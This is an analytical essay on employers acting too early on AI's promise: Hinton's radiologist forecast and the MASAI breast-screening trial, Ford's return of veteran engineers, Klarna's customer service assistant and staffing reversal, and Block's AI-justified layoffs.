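Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize in physics, made his forecast about radiologists at a Toronto conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. According to the podcast Data Skeptic, he compared them to a coyote already over the edge of a cliff. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, would outdo them in five years, then added that "it might be ten years". The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that two other leading AI researchers shared the stage and that neither objected.

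Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice, which depended on more assumptions. If reading images were only part of the job, hospitals would still need radiologists even if software read images better than any of them. The advice also depended on hospitals adopting the software before the next trainees qualified. In 2016 deep learning was already good at classifying images, but nobody had shown in a trial that it could take over a radiologist's caseload.

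Hinton has since narrowed the claim. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* quotes him as saying that AI will make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient". The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it no longer supports the advice to stop training radiologists.

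### What hospitals did

US hospitals fill most of their training posts through an annual national match. They offered 1,324 posts in diagnostic and interventional radiology in 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology fills all available positions on resident Match Day 2023* (2023), and a record 1,478 in 2026, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026). APDR, the association of US radiology programme directors, puts the increase in posts since 2018 at 12%. In Canada the number of posts fell from 84 in 2010 to 81 in 2020, a decline too small and gradual to attribute to Hinton's forecast.

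The workforce also grew. The number of active US radiologists has risen by about 10% in ten years, and their average pay was $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, increased its radiologists by 55% between 2016 and 2025, to 400 (Radiology Business, *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*). Over the same period, it built up a collection of about 250 AI models. Hospitals are also short of the technologists who operate the scanners. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, puts the shortage in the San Francisco Bay Area alone at 600.

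Some hospitals considered the forecast and rejected it. Matthew Callstrom, who chairs radiology at Mayo, recalled in Wesleyan University's *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2026) that his department did not expect AI to replace radiologists because "we knew how hard it is". But good judgement may not be the only reason hospitals kept training radiologists. Hundreds of programmes decide how many radiologists the United States trains, so no single executive could have stopped the intake the way three executives pushed through Phoenix. Trainees also read scans under supervision, often at night, and a hospital that stopped recruiting them would have had to pay someone else to do that work.

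### What medical students did

Even if hospitals did not act on the forecast, medical students could, by choosing another specialty. *Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Canadian Medical Students' Preference for Radiology Specialty* (Gong, Nugent and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 322 students. Only 29% thought AI would replace radiologists in the foreseeable future, but 68% thought it would reduce demand for them. Of those who would otherwise have put radiology first, one in six said anxiety about AI had ruled it out. *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology* (Sit, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 484 students at 19 medical schools, and 49% said AI made them less likely to consider radiology.

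Both surveys relied on volunteers, and students who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. Students who say they are less likely to choose radiology may also apply anyway. Application figures are better evidence of what students did, and they show no large move away from the specialty. Futela, Malhotra and colleagues report in *Recent Trends in Diagnostic Radiology Application and Match Rates* that competition for US posts increased sharply between 2016 and 2018, just after Hinton spoke, and has followed no consistent trend since. They found that the number of applicants rose by 9.4% between 2020 and 2025, while the number of posts rose slightly more.

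APDR counted 2,032 applicants to diagnostic programmes for 2026, 15.5% fewer than in 2023. Newer AI may have put some students off, although the figures don't include their reasons. Hospitals still had about 1.6 applicants for each of the 1,241 diagnostic posts, and in 2025 they filled more than 98% of their radiology places, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025).

### Why good image reading was not enough

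Most radiology software does one narrow job, such as finding a lung lesion or measuring a breast lump. A radiologist looking at a chest scan for a suspected clot may notice a tumour nobody asked about, compare it with a scan from two years earlier and phone the surgeon. The labour economist David Autor, quoted in New Savanna (2025), says that people who predict job losses often underestimate how complex the work is, and that "radiologists do a lot more than reading scans". Gans lists five roles that remain for people, including choosing which images to take and deciding when to overrule the software.

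Software that works at one hospital can also do worse at the next. A model learns from scans of particular patients on particular machines, and when either changes, its error rate can rise without anyone noticing. Vara, a Berlin company that sells AI for breast screening, writes that even the best model's performance can shift outside a study, such as when a clinic buys new equipment or a programme invites a different age group. Vara has a reason to stress this problem because it sells a monitoring system for it, but the warning also applies to its own screening AI.

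Liability gives hospitals another reason to keep a doctor involved. A radiologist who signs a report is responsible for it. If software clears a scan alone and misses a cancer, the patient may have to establish whether the hospital or the manufacturer was at fault. A hospital can avoid much of that uncertainty by having a radiologist sign every report, but then it needs enough radiologists to sign them. The law could eventually push hospitals toward AI instead. John Halamka, a Mayo Clinic executive quoted by New Savanna, expects that in five years "it will be malpractice not to use A.I.", though he expects people and AI to work together.

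Demand for scans also grows, and this can absorb the time that software saves. If a department's radiologists spend half their day reading images and software cuts reading time by 30%, that frees 15% of the day, so the same staff can handle about 18% more patients. If the number of patients grows by 3% a year, the department will need all its radiologists again in under six years. Faster and cheaper reading may speed up that growth, because doctors order more scans when they are easy to get. So far, though, aging populations and wider screening could explain much of the increase without AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that guidelines now recommend mammograms (breast X-rays) for women in their forties and early seventies.

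### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The strongest evidence for the software comes from breast screening. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, although about 97% are normal. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could make some of those second readings unnecessary. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

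The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software sent some mammograms to one radiologist and others to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last one. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the share of healthy women it correctly cleared. The detection figures come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

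| Measure | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance that AI support would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above the standard rate. The rate with AI support was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI support therefore passed, but the trial does not establish that it reduces interval cancers. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant.

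AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations went to a single reader. Under standard practice, 1,000 women need two readings each, or 2,000 in total. If 900 women need one reading and 100 need two, the total falls to 1,100, a reduction of 45%. Radiologists in the United States would reduce their workload much less this way, because one radiologist usually reads each mammogram there.

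Results elsewhere point in the same direction. In Germany, a study of more than 460,000 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.7 without it. According to MedTech Dive, the study was not randomized, and Vara, whose software it tested, paid for it. A British study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, found 10.4% more cancers with AI, which could also cut workload by up to 31%.

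In MASAI at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial supports replacing many second readers but not the first. The researchers published the main result almost five years after enrolling the first women in April 2021, about as long as Hinton first predicted software would take to overtake radiologists.

### Software that reads alone

In September 2026 Vara received the first European certification for AI that reports a screening mammogram as normal with no radiologist looking at it. Constantin (2026) explains in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the certificate covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms, and that any examination the software does not classify as clearly normal goes to at least one radiologist. Constantin also points out that Vara's main study tested a different use of the software, in which radiologists read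 alongside it.

Vara itself does not expect screening programmes to adopt the new mode at once, and national guidelines may not yet permit it. Its monitoring system tracks measures such as the cancer detection rate at each site, and returns a site to full reading by radiologists if these measures move outside set limits. This safeguard works only if the programme still has enough radiologists to take over, which it would not if it had cut its staff to match the software's best months.

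In the United States, software is moving from marking images towards writing reports. In September 2026 the Food and Drug Administration cleared a tool that finds and marks several kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The agency has also given software that drafts whole reports "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but is not approval. Aidoc's product received it by June, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026), and Harrison.ai's received it in November, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

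Hinton's forecast about reading images now looks early rather than wrong. Software used alongside radiologists already improves on standard practice in breast screening, and it may soon report many normal mammograms alone. It did not take over the whole job within his ten years, but it still could. The advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists was still a mistake. Even if software replaced most radiologists in 2032, those who began training in 2017 would have had about ten years of useful work first.

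### If training had stopped in 2017

A US radiologist usually trains for five years after medical school, one in general clinical work and four in radiology, and most then add a year in a subspecialty. A doctor who was an undergraduate when Hinton spoke was still in the second year of residency, the hospital training after medical school, when writing in The New Republic in 2024.

If US hospitals had accepted no new radiology trainees from the 2017 match onwards, the number of newly qualified radiologists would have stayed the same for five years, because earlier trainees were still finishing. Hospitals would have lost the new trainees' work from about 2018, but a manager looking only at the number of specialists could have called the policy harmless until 2022.

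By mid-2026, five classes of about 1,200 people each, somewhat below the 2022 intake, would then have been missing, for a total of 6,000 radiologists. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* (Christensen, Parikh and colleagues, 2025) counted 37,482 radiologists treating Medicare patients in 2023, so the country would have lost roughly one in six. The workforce would have shrunk by about 8% in a decade instead of growing by about 10%. Some older radiologists might have postponed retirement and hospitals might have recruited more from abroad, which would have reduced the loss. The software would have helped too, but MASAI's savings apply to one kind of scan and come mostly from skipping a second reading that American hospitals rarely do.

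Reversing the policy would have been slow. If hospitals reopened their programmes in the March 2027 match, the first new radiologists would qualify in 2032. By then the country would also have lost the roughly 6,900 people who took up posts between 2022 and 2026, bringing the total loss to nearly 13,000. Even the 2032 date assumes that the programmes could restart at full size after ten years without new trainees, when many of the radiologists who used to teach would have retired.

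## Ford and Klarna: companies that brought people back

American hospitals kept training radiologists, so they never had to test how quickly they could replace them. The carmaker Ford and the Swedish payments company Klarna both came to rely heavily on AI, found the quality too low and recruited people. There is no public evidence that Ford dismissed its experienced engineers because of AI, and Klarna expected its workforce to keep shrinking even as it recruited people for customer service. Even so, news reports often describe both as companies that fired staff because of AI, regretted it and hired them back.

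### What Ford's executives said

Charles Poon, who heads vehicle hardware engineering at Ford, told reporters on a call on 24 June 2026 that the company had wrongly assumed that introducing AI and feeding it the design requirements would produce a high-quality product. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said on the same call that Ford had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted, according to TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*.

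Over three years Ford added about 350 veteran engineers, whom it calls "gray beards". TTNews reports that many were former employees and others came from suppliers. But Ford later said it had added them "through internal promotions or new talent", according to Rosenholtz in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*. None of these accounts gives the number who had worked at Ford before, so headlines about 350 "rehired" engineers overstate what is known.

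The veterans have no daily production duties. They run mandatory weekly design reviews, where they look for ways a part could fail once it is built. They also train younger engineers and rework the AI tools, including their training data, according to The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026).

The design requirements might not have been enough because they can omit what engineers learned from earlier models. For example, a requirement might state that a hose connector must withstand a certain pressure. An engineer who has worked on several generations of a truck may remember a similar connector that passed every test and then cracked after three winters of road salt. If nobody wrote that down, an AI tool that works from the requirements lacks the information it needs to flag the new connector.

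Ford's factory cameras would not catch this fault either. *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company uses more than 1,000 of them in 33 plants to check details such as hose and electrical connections, and that the system alerts a worker when it finds a problem. A camera can confirm that a connector is fitted correctly, but the connector may still be badly designed.

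### Why the engineers had left

FOX 2 Detroit's *Ford AI challenges* reports that Ford hired the engineers after "AI-related layoffs", but Ford's executives did not say this. According to The Next Web, Poon said experienced people had left before Ford could build their knowledge into its automated systems, but was vague about why.

The job cuts Ford announced in those years had other stated reasons. In summer 2022 the company cut 3,000 white-collar workers and 1,000 contractors, mainly in the United States. In June 2023 it cut several hundred more salaried jobs, mostly in engineering. Michigan Public's *Ford cutting several hundred white-collar jobs to reduce cost* (2023) attributes those cuts to cost and the move to electric vehicles. Some specialists had reason to leave even earlier. According to the business school IMD, Ford's engine designers felt marginalised almost overnight when the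 company began shifting investment from combustion engines to electric vehicles in the late 2010s.

Ford has cut about 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020 and added roughly one veteran engineer for every fifteen jobs cut. It began adding veterans at about the time of the 2023 cuts, so it may have been dismissing some engineers while recruiting others. That would make more sense if Ford was moving money from one kind of engineering to another than if it had simply discovered that it needed its old staff back.

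AI may still have played a part. Managers who expect software to check designs have less reason to persuade an experienced engineer to stay, or spend months recording what the engineer knows. Poon admitted that Ford "didn't pay as much attention as we should have" to its most knowledgeable engineers, which fits this explanation. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, has also predicted that AI will replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States, but his prediction is weak evidence about why people left earlier.

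Ford therefore appears to have deferred prematurely on quality control, where its executives say they expected too much of the tools. The evidence does not show that it cut engineers for the same reason. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs an incident database whose entry *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026) classes the case as one in which AI led directly to defective vehicles. That goes further than the executives, Poon and Galhotra, who did not connect any particular defect or recall to an AI tool in their published remarks.

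### What improved Ford's quality

The day after the call, Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in the research firm JD Power's (2026) annual survey of new-car quality, up from tenth a year earlier. Owners reported 152 problems per 100 Ford vehicles in the first 90 days, against an industry average of 175. Ford's figure had fallen by 41, or 21%, in a year. The industry average had fallen by 17, or 9%, with better cupholders contributing the most to the improvement.

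Ford improved by about 24 problems per 100 vehicles, even after allowing for the industry-wide trend. The veteran engineers are only one of the reasons the company gives. According to Ford (2026), it put its engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality teams under one manager in 2023, and over a few years it replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in those areas. It also began checking suppliers' designs earlier, and credits this with a 30% drop in problems when new vehicles launch.

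Software testing probably accounts for a large part of the result. Ford set up a 40-person software quality team and added more than 100,000 automated tests that use AI. Poon said in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough* that engineers can rerun the tests after a late code change. Ford's biggest gain was in infotainment, which covers screens, audio and phone connections. It beat the industry average there by 11 points according to one company account and by 12.2 points according to another, Ford's press release (2026). Its overall lead was 23 points, so about half of it came from an area where software tests are likely to matter more than design reviews of mechanical parts.

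A Ford spokesperson told the Associated Press that AI had been "an important part of our quality gains", alongside its teams' technical expertise (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants workers back*). Because Ford made all these changes over the same few years, nobody outside the company can tell how much the veterans contributed. The case is better evidence that AI tools need experienced people to set them up than that the tools do not work.

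The survey also doesn't measure how well the vehicles will last. Ford issued more than 150 recalls in 2025, covering about 13 million vehicles, according to CarBuzz's *Ford Discovered An Upside to Recalling 13 Million Vehicles Last Year* (2026). By late June 2026 it had issued another 51, covering more than 11 million. Galhotra fairly calls recalls a "lagging indicator", since a recall in 2026 may concern a part that engineers designed years earlier. But that delay also means recalls cannot yet confirm that Ford's new designs are better. Early in 2026 Ford was still below average in JD Power's separate study of three-year-old vehicles, although it was among the most improved brands, ArcaMax reported. Warranty costs, which fell in 2025, are an earlier sign of progress.

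### Klarna's 700 agents

Klarna, which lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, had better evidence for its AI than Ford has made public. In February 2024 it published results from the first month of a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's models. The assistant held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did "the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents", according to Klarna (2024). Klarna also reported that customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries and got their problems solved in under two minutes instead of eleven. It expected the assistant to improve its 2024 profit by $40 million. OpenAI's *Klarna* gives the same figures, but it is not independent confirmation because OpenAI supplied the technology.

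These results came from real customers, so they demonstrate the assistant's capability for the chats it handled, but they do not show that it could handle the rest. For 700 people to hold 2.3 million conversations in a month, each would have to handle about 150 every working day. A person could do that only if many of the conversations were very short or several ran at once, which suggests that much of the assistant's work was simple.

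One outside test supports this reading. Gergely Orosz, who writes about software engineering, tried the assistant in 2024 and found it "underwhelming" because it recited Klarna's documents and quickly passed him on to a person. He also praised it for not making things up. Ivanova (2025) reports in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that Orosz described the assistant as a filter in front of customer support. A filter can save a company a lot of money, but the company still needs people to help the customers it passes on.

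The figure of 700 measures workload, and Klarna did not dismiss 700 of its own employees when it introduced the assistant. It had outsourced its customer service (Fortune, 2024), so most savings there would have come from contracts with other firms.

### The hiring freeze

Klarna reduced its own staff mainly by not replacing people who left. EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans* reports that the company froze hiring for all jobs except engineering in December 2023. Klarna began the freeze before it had results from its AI customer service assistant, which had been live worldwide for only one month when the company reported on it at the end of February 2024. The freeze also covered jobs such as marketing, to which the customer service results did not apply.

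About 20% of Klarna's employees leave each year. At that rate, a company of 5,000 that replaces nobody has 4,000 employees after one year and 3,200 after two, without layoffs. This is gentler than dismissing people, and the company can stop at any point by hiring again. But the company does not choose who leaves, and it may lose people whose work no AI system can do yet.

Klarna had more than 7,000 employees in 2022 and about 3,000 by May 2025. AI does not explain the whole decline. Investors valued the company at $45.6 billion in 2021 and $6.7 billion a year later, and it responded by cutting costs and outsourcing more of its operations, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). Outsourcing existing work reduces a company's headcount even if the same number of people do the work.

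### What Klarna reversed in 2025

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". He said that in future customers would always be able to speak to a person.

Klarna started with two new agents, in what Siemiatkowski called an "Uber type of setup" that let them log in from home and choose their hours. He hoped to attract students, people in rural areas and Klarna's own customers. The Star reported that the new agents would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" Klarna employed through contractors. The plan left the AI assistant in place.

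Klarna kept to its staffing plans elsewhere. In the same interview, Siemiatkowski said he expected the workforce to fall to about 2,500 within a year. A spokesperson told Ivanova that, apart from hiring the freelance service agents, Klarna would still not replace employees who left and was "very much still AI-first". Later that month Siemiatkowski clarified his remarks, and March (2025), in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, described the company as refining its use of AI. By June he was presenting human service as VIP treatment, according to Davis (2025), in *Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service*.

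Klarna's own figures for that spring do not show lower quality. According to Finextra, the company reported that customer service costs per transaction had fallen by 40% in two years while customer satisfaction held steady. Quality could still have fallen in the difficult cases, because an average can hide such a decline. Suppose that out of every 100 customers, 90 have a simple question and 10 have a difficult one, and that human agents satisfy 80% of each group. An assistant that satisfies 77 of the 90 and only 3 of the 10 also satisfies 80% overall, but satisfaction among customers with difficult questions has dropped from 80% to 30%. Whether this happened at Klarna is unknown, but a company that tracked only the average would not notice if it did.

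The assistant's workload kept growing after the admission. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). In the same article, the analyst Kate Leggett criticizes Klarna for having "overpivoted" on AI.

In February 2026 he told an interviewer that Klarna would keep shrinking through attrition because he had "seen the acceleration of AI" (Fortune, 2026). City AM's *Klarna swings back to profit after delivering second $1bn quarter* reported that Klarna's headcount in the first quarter was half what it had been at the start of 2022, and that its revenue per employee had risen about fourfold to $1.4 million. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) describes a personal AI assistant that finds and buys products for customers.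 The company opened a waiting list for it in November 2026 and, on the same day, reported quarterly revenue of $1.009 billion, up 12% from a year earlier, and a net loss of $65 million (Klarna, 2026).

These results show that Klarna's reversal was narrow. It restored the option of talking to a person and carried on with the rest of its plan. The results don't show whether the hiring freeze was wise, because revenue per employee also rises when a company sells more or outsources more.

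### Why Klarna could recover faster than Ford

A customer service agent can learn a company's products and refund rules in weeks. Klarna could also start with two recruits because it still had a few thousand outsourced agents to take the calls that its assistant passed on. Its mistake had made its customer service worse, but Klarna could still provide that service.

Ford needed people with knowledge that takes decades to acquire. If a carmaker redesigns a truck every six years, an engineer needs 18 years to see three redesigns through, and no training budget can shorten that by much. Ford had to find people who already had the experience, and it took three years to add 350, about ten a month. It promoted some from its own staff and hired others from suppliers, which then lost that experience. Ford was fortunate that some of its former engineers were still available and willing to return.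 Ten years later, many of them would have retired for good.

The damage also lasts longer at Ford. A Klarna customer who gets a poor answer can ask for a person and may have the problem solved that day. A flawed part goes into every vehicle Ford builds until someone notices, and the company then has to repair vehicles already on the road. By mid-2024 recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year, Rogelberg reports, though how much of this was related to automated quality checks is unknown.

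### How the failures came to light

Ford could not hide its poor quality, because carmakers have to announce safety recalls and JD Power publishes its rankings whether or not a company likes them. But the public learned that automated systems were part of the reason only when Ford's executives said so, a day before JD Power announced that the company had reached the top of its rankings.

Outsiders had less information about Klarna. Each customer could judge only their own case, and the company's published figures showed faster service and steady satisfaction. Without Siemiatkowski's interview, there would have been little public evidence of a general decline. He gave no measurements, so the size of the decline is still hard to judge.

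Both cases are therefore known mainly because executives chose to talk about them. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, which develops employment tests, told Bussewitz that companies do not always publicise such reversals, partly because their shareholders may have welcomed the original cuts. News reports may also miss firms that quietly hire a few contractors to repair an AI system's work, as well as firms whose early cuts worked well.

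## Block's job cuts, and how common such cuts are

On 26 February 2026 the American payments company Block, which owns Square and Cash App, announced that it would shrink from over 10,000 employees to just under 6,000, saying that AI let a smaller team do more. Klarna and Ford have brought people back and admitted relying too much on AI. Block has admitted no such mistake, and its profits have grown since the cuts. But it had hired heavily during the pandemic, so it might have managed with far fewer people even without AI.

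### Dorsey's argument

Jack Dorsey, Block's chief executive, explained the cuts in Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*. He wrote that a much smaller team using the company's AI tools could "do more and do it better", and that the tools were improving faster every week. He thought most companies were late to realise this, and expected most to make similar changes within a year.

Dorsey also preferred one large cut to several small ones. eWeek's *More Tech Layoffs* quotes him as saying he could either "cut gradually over months or years as this shift plays out" or act at once. He argued that repeated rounds damage morale, focus and trust. According to Fortune (2026), he later said on a podcast that he had not wanted to make the cuts "with our backs against a wall", and that acting early let Block be more generous to the people leaving.

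This argument has a problem. If AI tools keep improving, a company that cuts only the jobs its tools can do today will have more jobs to cut next year. It can avoid later cuts only by shrinking now to the size it expects to need, which means acting on what it predicts its tools will be able to do.

### What Block had shown by February

Block's finance and operations chief, Amrita Ahuja, made the most detailed public case for the cuts. In *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*, Estrada (2026) reports that Block had used its own AI agent, Goose, for about 18 months, and that output per engineer had risen 40% since September. Ahuja also said that a team had built a lending risk model in a fraction of the usual three months.

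A 40% gain would not by itself justify the cuts. It would let 71 engineers do the work of 100, enough to support a 29% reduction. Block cut about 40% of its whole workforce, so the remaining employees would each have to do about 67% more to get the same work done. Ahuja gave no similar figure for employees outside engineering.

Block intended to drop some of its work, however. Dorsey's letter promised "extreme focus" on four areas, and Ahuja acknowledged that the remaining employees would have more to do in the near term. She also said managers had planned the cuts from the bottom up, with no overall target, and had aimed to protect reliability, compliance and risk management. Block may therefore have had better evidence about particular teams than it published.

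Ahuja's other evidence was gross profit (revenue minus the direct costs of providing a service) per employee. Block made about $500,000 per employee in 2019, $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and its forecast for 2026 implied about $2 million.

The 2026 figure for gross profit per employee can't support the decision, because the layoffs produce most of the increase. Block earned $10.36 billion in gross profit in 2025. If it earned the same amount with 6,000 employees, gross profit per employee would rise from about $1 million to $1.7 million without anyone becoming more productive.

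The earlier increase is better evidence, but AI is only one possible cause. Gross profit grew by 17% in 2025, while gross profit per employee rose by about a third, so nearly half of that rise came from having fewer employees. Much of the profit growth also came from lending. Block's quarterly gross profit rose by $561 million between the last quarters of 2024 and 2025, and $384 million of that came from its financial services, mainly consumer loans. A lender can increase its profit by lending more, even if its engineers don't write code any faster. Estrada (2026), in *Why Block's COO is tracking 'gross profit per employee'*, also notes that market conditions, new products and cost control affect the measure.

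Block's shares closed at $54.53 on the day of the announcement, then rose about 26% to nearly $69 in after-hours trading (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*). The layoffs may not explain the whole jump, because Block also reported strong results and raised its profit forecast that evening. Investors were betting on future profits and had no way to test whether the AI tools could do the work.

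### Results since the cuts

Block raised its forecast three more times in 2026. The figures below come from its February and May letters, SiliconANGLE's *Block shares slip despite second-quarter beat and raised 2026 guidance* (2026), Shaju and Srivastava's *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (2026), and Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*.

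| Quarter | Gross profit | Growth on a year earlier | Forecast for 2026, as updated with these results |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | $2.87 billion | 24% | $12.20 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $2.91 billion | 27% | $12.33 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $3.17 billion | 25% | $12.51 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $3.24 billion | 22% | $12.63 billion |

The cuts have not visibly hurt Block's business. They also did not start its growth, which had accelerated before the cuts, from 9% in the first quarter of 2025 to 24% in the fourth.

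The effect of the layoffs should be clearest in Block's costs. Baller Alert reports that Block had recorded $495 million in restructuring charges by September and expected to save $800 million to $900 million a year. At that rate, the savings would cover the charges in about seven months. They would also amount to $200 million to $225 million a quarter, about half of the $443 million rise in Block's adjusted operating income in the third quarter. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the rise almost entirely to Cash App's lending, which seems inconsistent with savings that large.

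Block's spending on product development fell by much less than its workforce did. It was $636 million in the third quarter, 11% less than a year earlier, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026). Block may have cut more jobs in other departments, or spent some of the savings on AI.

The best evidence for Dorsey's view of the tools came in May, in Block's *Form 8-K* (2026). By mid-April each engineer was making more than 2.5 times as many changes to live code as in January. An AI tool called Builderbot was making 15% of the changes, with a person deciding only whether to release them. The rate of incidents after a code change was more than 40% lower in the first quarter than in the previous quarter.

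Part of the increase in changes per engineer may come from having fewer engineers. If Block cut its engineers by 40% and the total number of changes stayed the same, changes per engineer would rise to 1.67 times the earlier level. A rise to 2.5 times would still mean that the total had grown by about half. That would be impressive for a much smaller team, although the number of changes is a poor guide to their value. AI tools may also split work into smaller pieces, each less likely to cause an incident. Block partly credits a broader reliability effort for the fall in incidents.

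Block did not have these results in February. Judging by the evidence it published then, it had demonstrated part of the capability it needed in engineering and was relying on a projection for the rest, so the decision was at least partly premature.

### The November cuts

On 4 November, the day after reporting its third-quarter results, Block told more employees that it was eliminating their jobs. The cuts affected customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content operations, according to Baller Alert, an entertainment site relaying a Business Insider report. The message to employees mentioned "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but not AI specifically. Block has not disclosed how many people it cut and declined to comment.

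Eight months earlier, Dorsey had argued that one decisive cut was better than repeated rounds. Block says the February restructuring ended in the second quarter, which would make the November cuts a separate decision, though employees may not see much difference. Dorsey had also associated acting early with generosity to departing staff, but those who lost their jobs in November could receive only three months of health cover, compared with six in February.

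The new round of cuts does not show that the AI tools failed. The tools may have improved and made more jobs unnecessary, or Block may have cut too few jobs in some teams in February. But employees still faced another round after that large cut.

### Had Block simply hired too many people?

Some critics saw the February layoffs as AI washing, meaning that managers cited AI for a decision they had made for other reasons. Block had grown from a few thousand employees in 2019 to about 13,000 in late 2023. Dorsey wrote at the time that the company's growth had "far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue".

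Block had been cutting jobs for two years before it named AI as the main reason. It eliminated about 1,000 positions in January 2024 and laid off 931 people in March 2025, according to *Jack Dorsey's Block looking to cut up to 10% of workforce* (2026), published by The Block, an unrelated news site. Bloomberg Law's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reports that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged. Less than three weeks before the February announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that up to 10% of employees were at risk of losing their jobs in annual performance reviews.

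Dorsey had also ruled out AI as a reason for the 2025 layoffs. His email to employees listed "replacing folks with AI" among the things Block was not trying to do, according to PYMNTS's *Block Cuts 8% of Staff Citing ‘Strategy’ and ‘Performance’ Issues*. Employees had been using Goose for about six months by then. Dorsey may have changed his mind because AI improved so much over the following year, or he may have found a more attractive explanation for cuts he wanted anyway.

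Dorsey accepts that Block over-hired during the pandemic, partly because it built separate organisations for Square and Cash App. He says Block corrected this in 2024, and that blaming the cuts on over-hiring alone ignores the company's expansion into lending and banking. Ahuja points out that gross profit per employee stayed at about $500,000 while the workforce grew, so the business grew as fast as its staff. This is a reasonable reply, but it fits poorly with Dorsey's statement in 2023. A software company can also usually serve more customers without a proportional increase in staff, so flat gross profit per employee may be a sign of over-hiring.

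Block's results since February do not settle the dispute, because the company could have kept growing after the cuts whether its AI tools had taken over the work or it had employed thousands of people it did not need. A breakdown of the lost jobs by team, with what the tools could do in each team, would be more informative, but Block has not published one.

AI and pandemic over-hiring probably both contributed to Block's cuts. Block had already shed about 3,000 of its 13,000 employees by the end of 2025, so the next 4,000 were probably not all surplus from the pandemic. But the published productivity gain was too small to explain a 40% cut. Over-hiring would help explain how Block could cut so many more jobs than that gain accounted for without obvious damage.

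### What the profit figures leave out

Gross profit is a particularly poor measure of risk at Block because the company does not deduct loan losses from it. Shaju and Srivastava report that Block's losses on transactions, loans and money owed by consumers rose 65.6% from a year earlier to $601.7 million in the third quarter, an increase of about $238 million. Gross profit rose by about $578 million over the same period.

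Higher losses may not mean that Block is managing risk badly. A lender that makes more loans should expect more of them to fail, and Ahuja told Reuters that repayment rates remained strong. But losses grew faster than the volume of new consumer loans, which rose by only 40%, according to 24/7 Wall St. The types of loan Block makes are also changing, which makes the two growth rates hard to compare. There is no public evidence that the layoffs caused the increase in losses.

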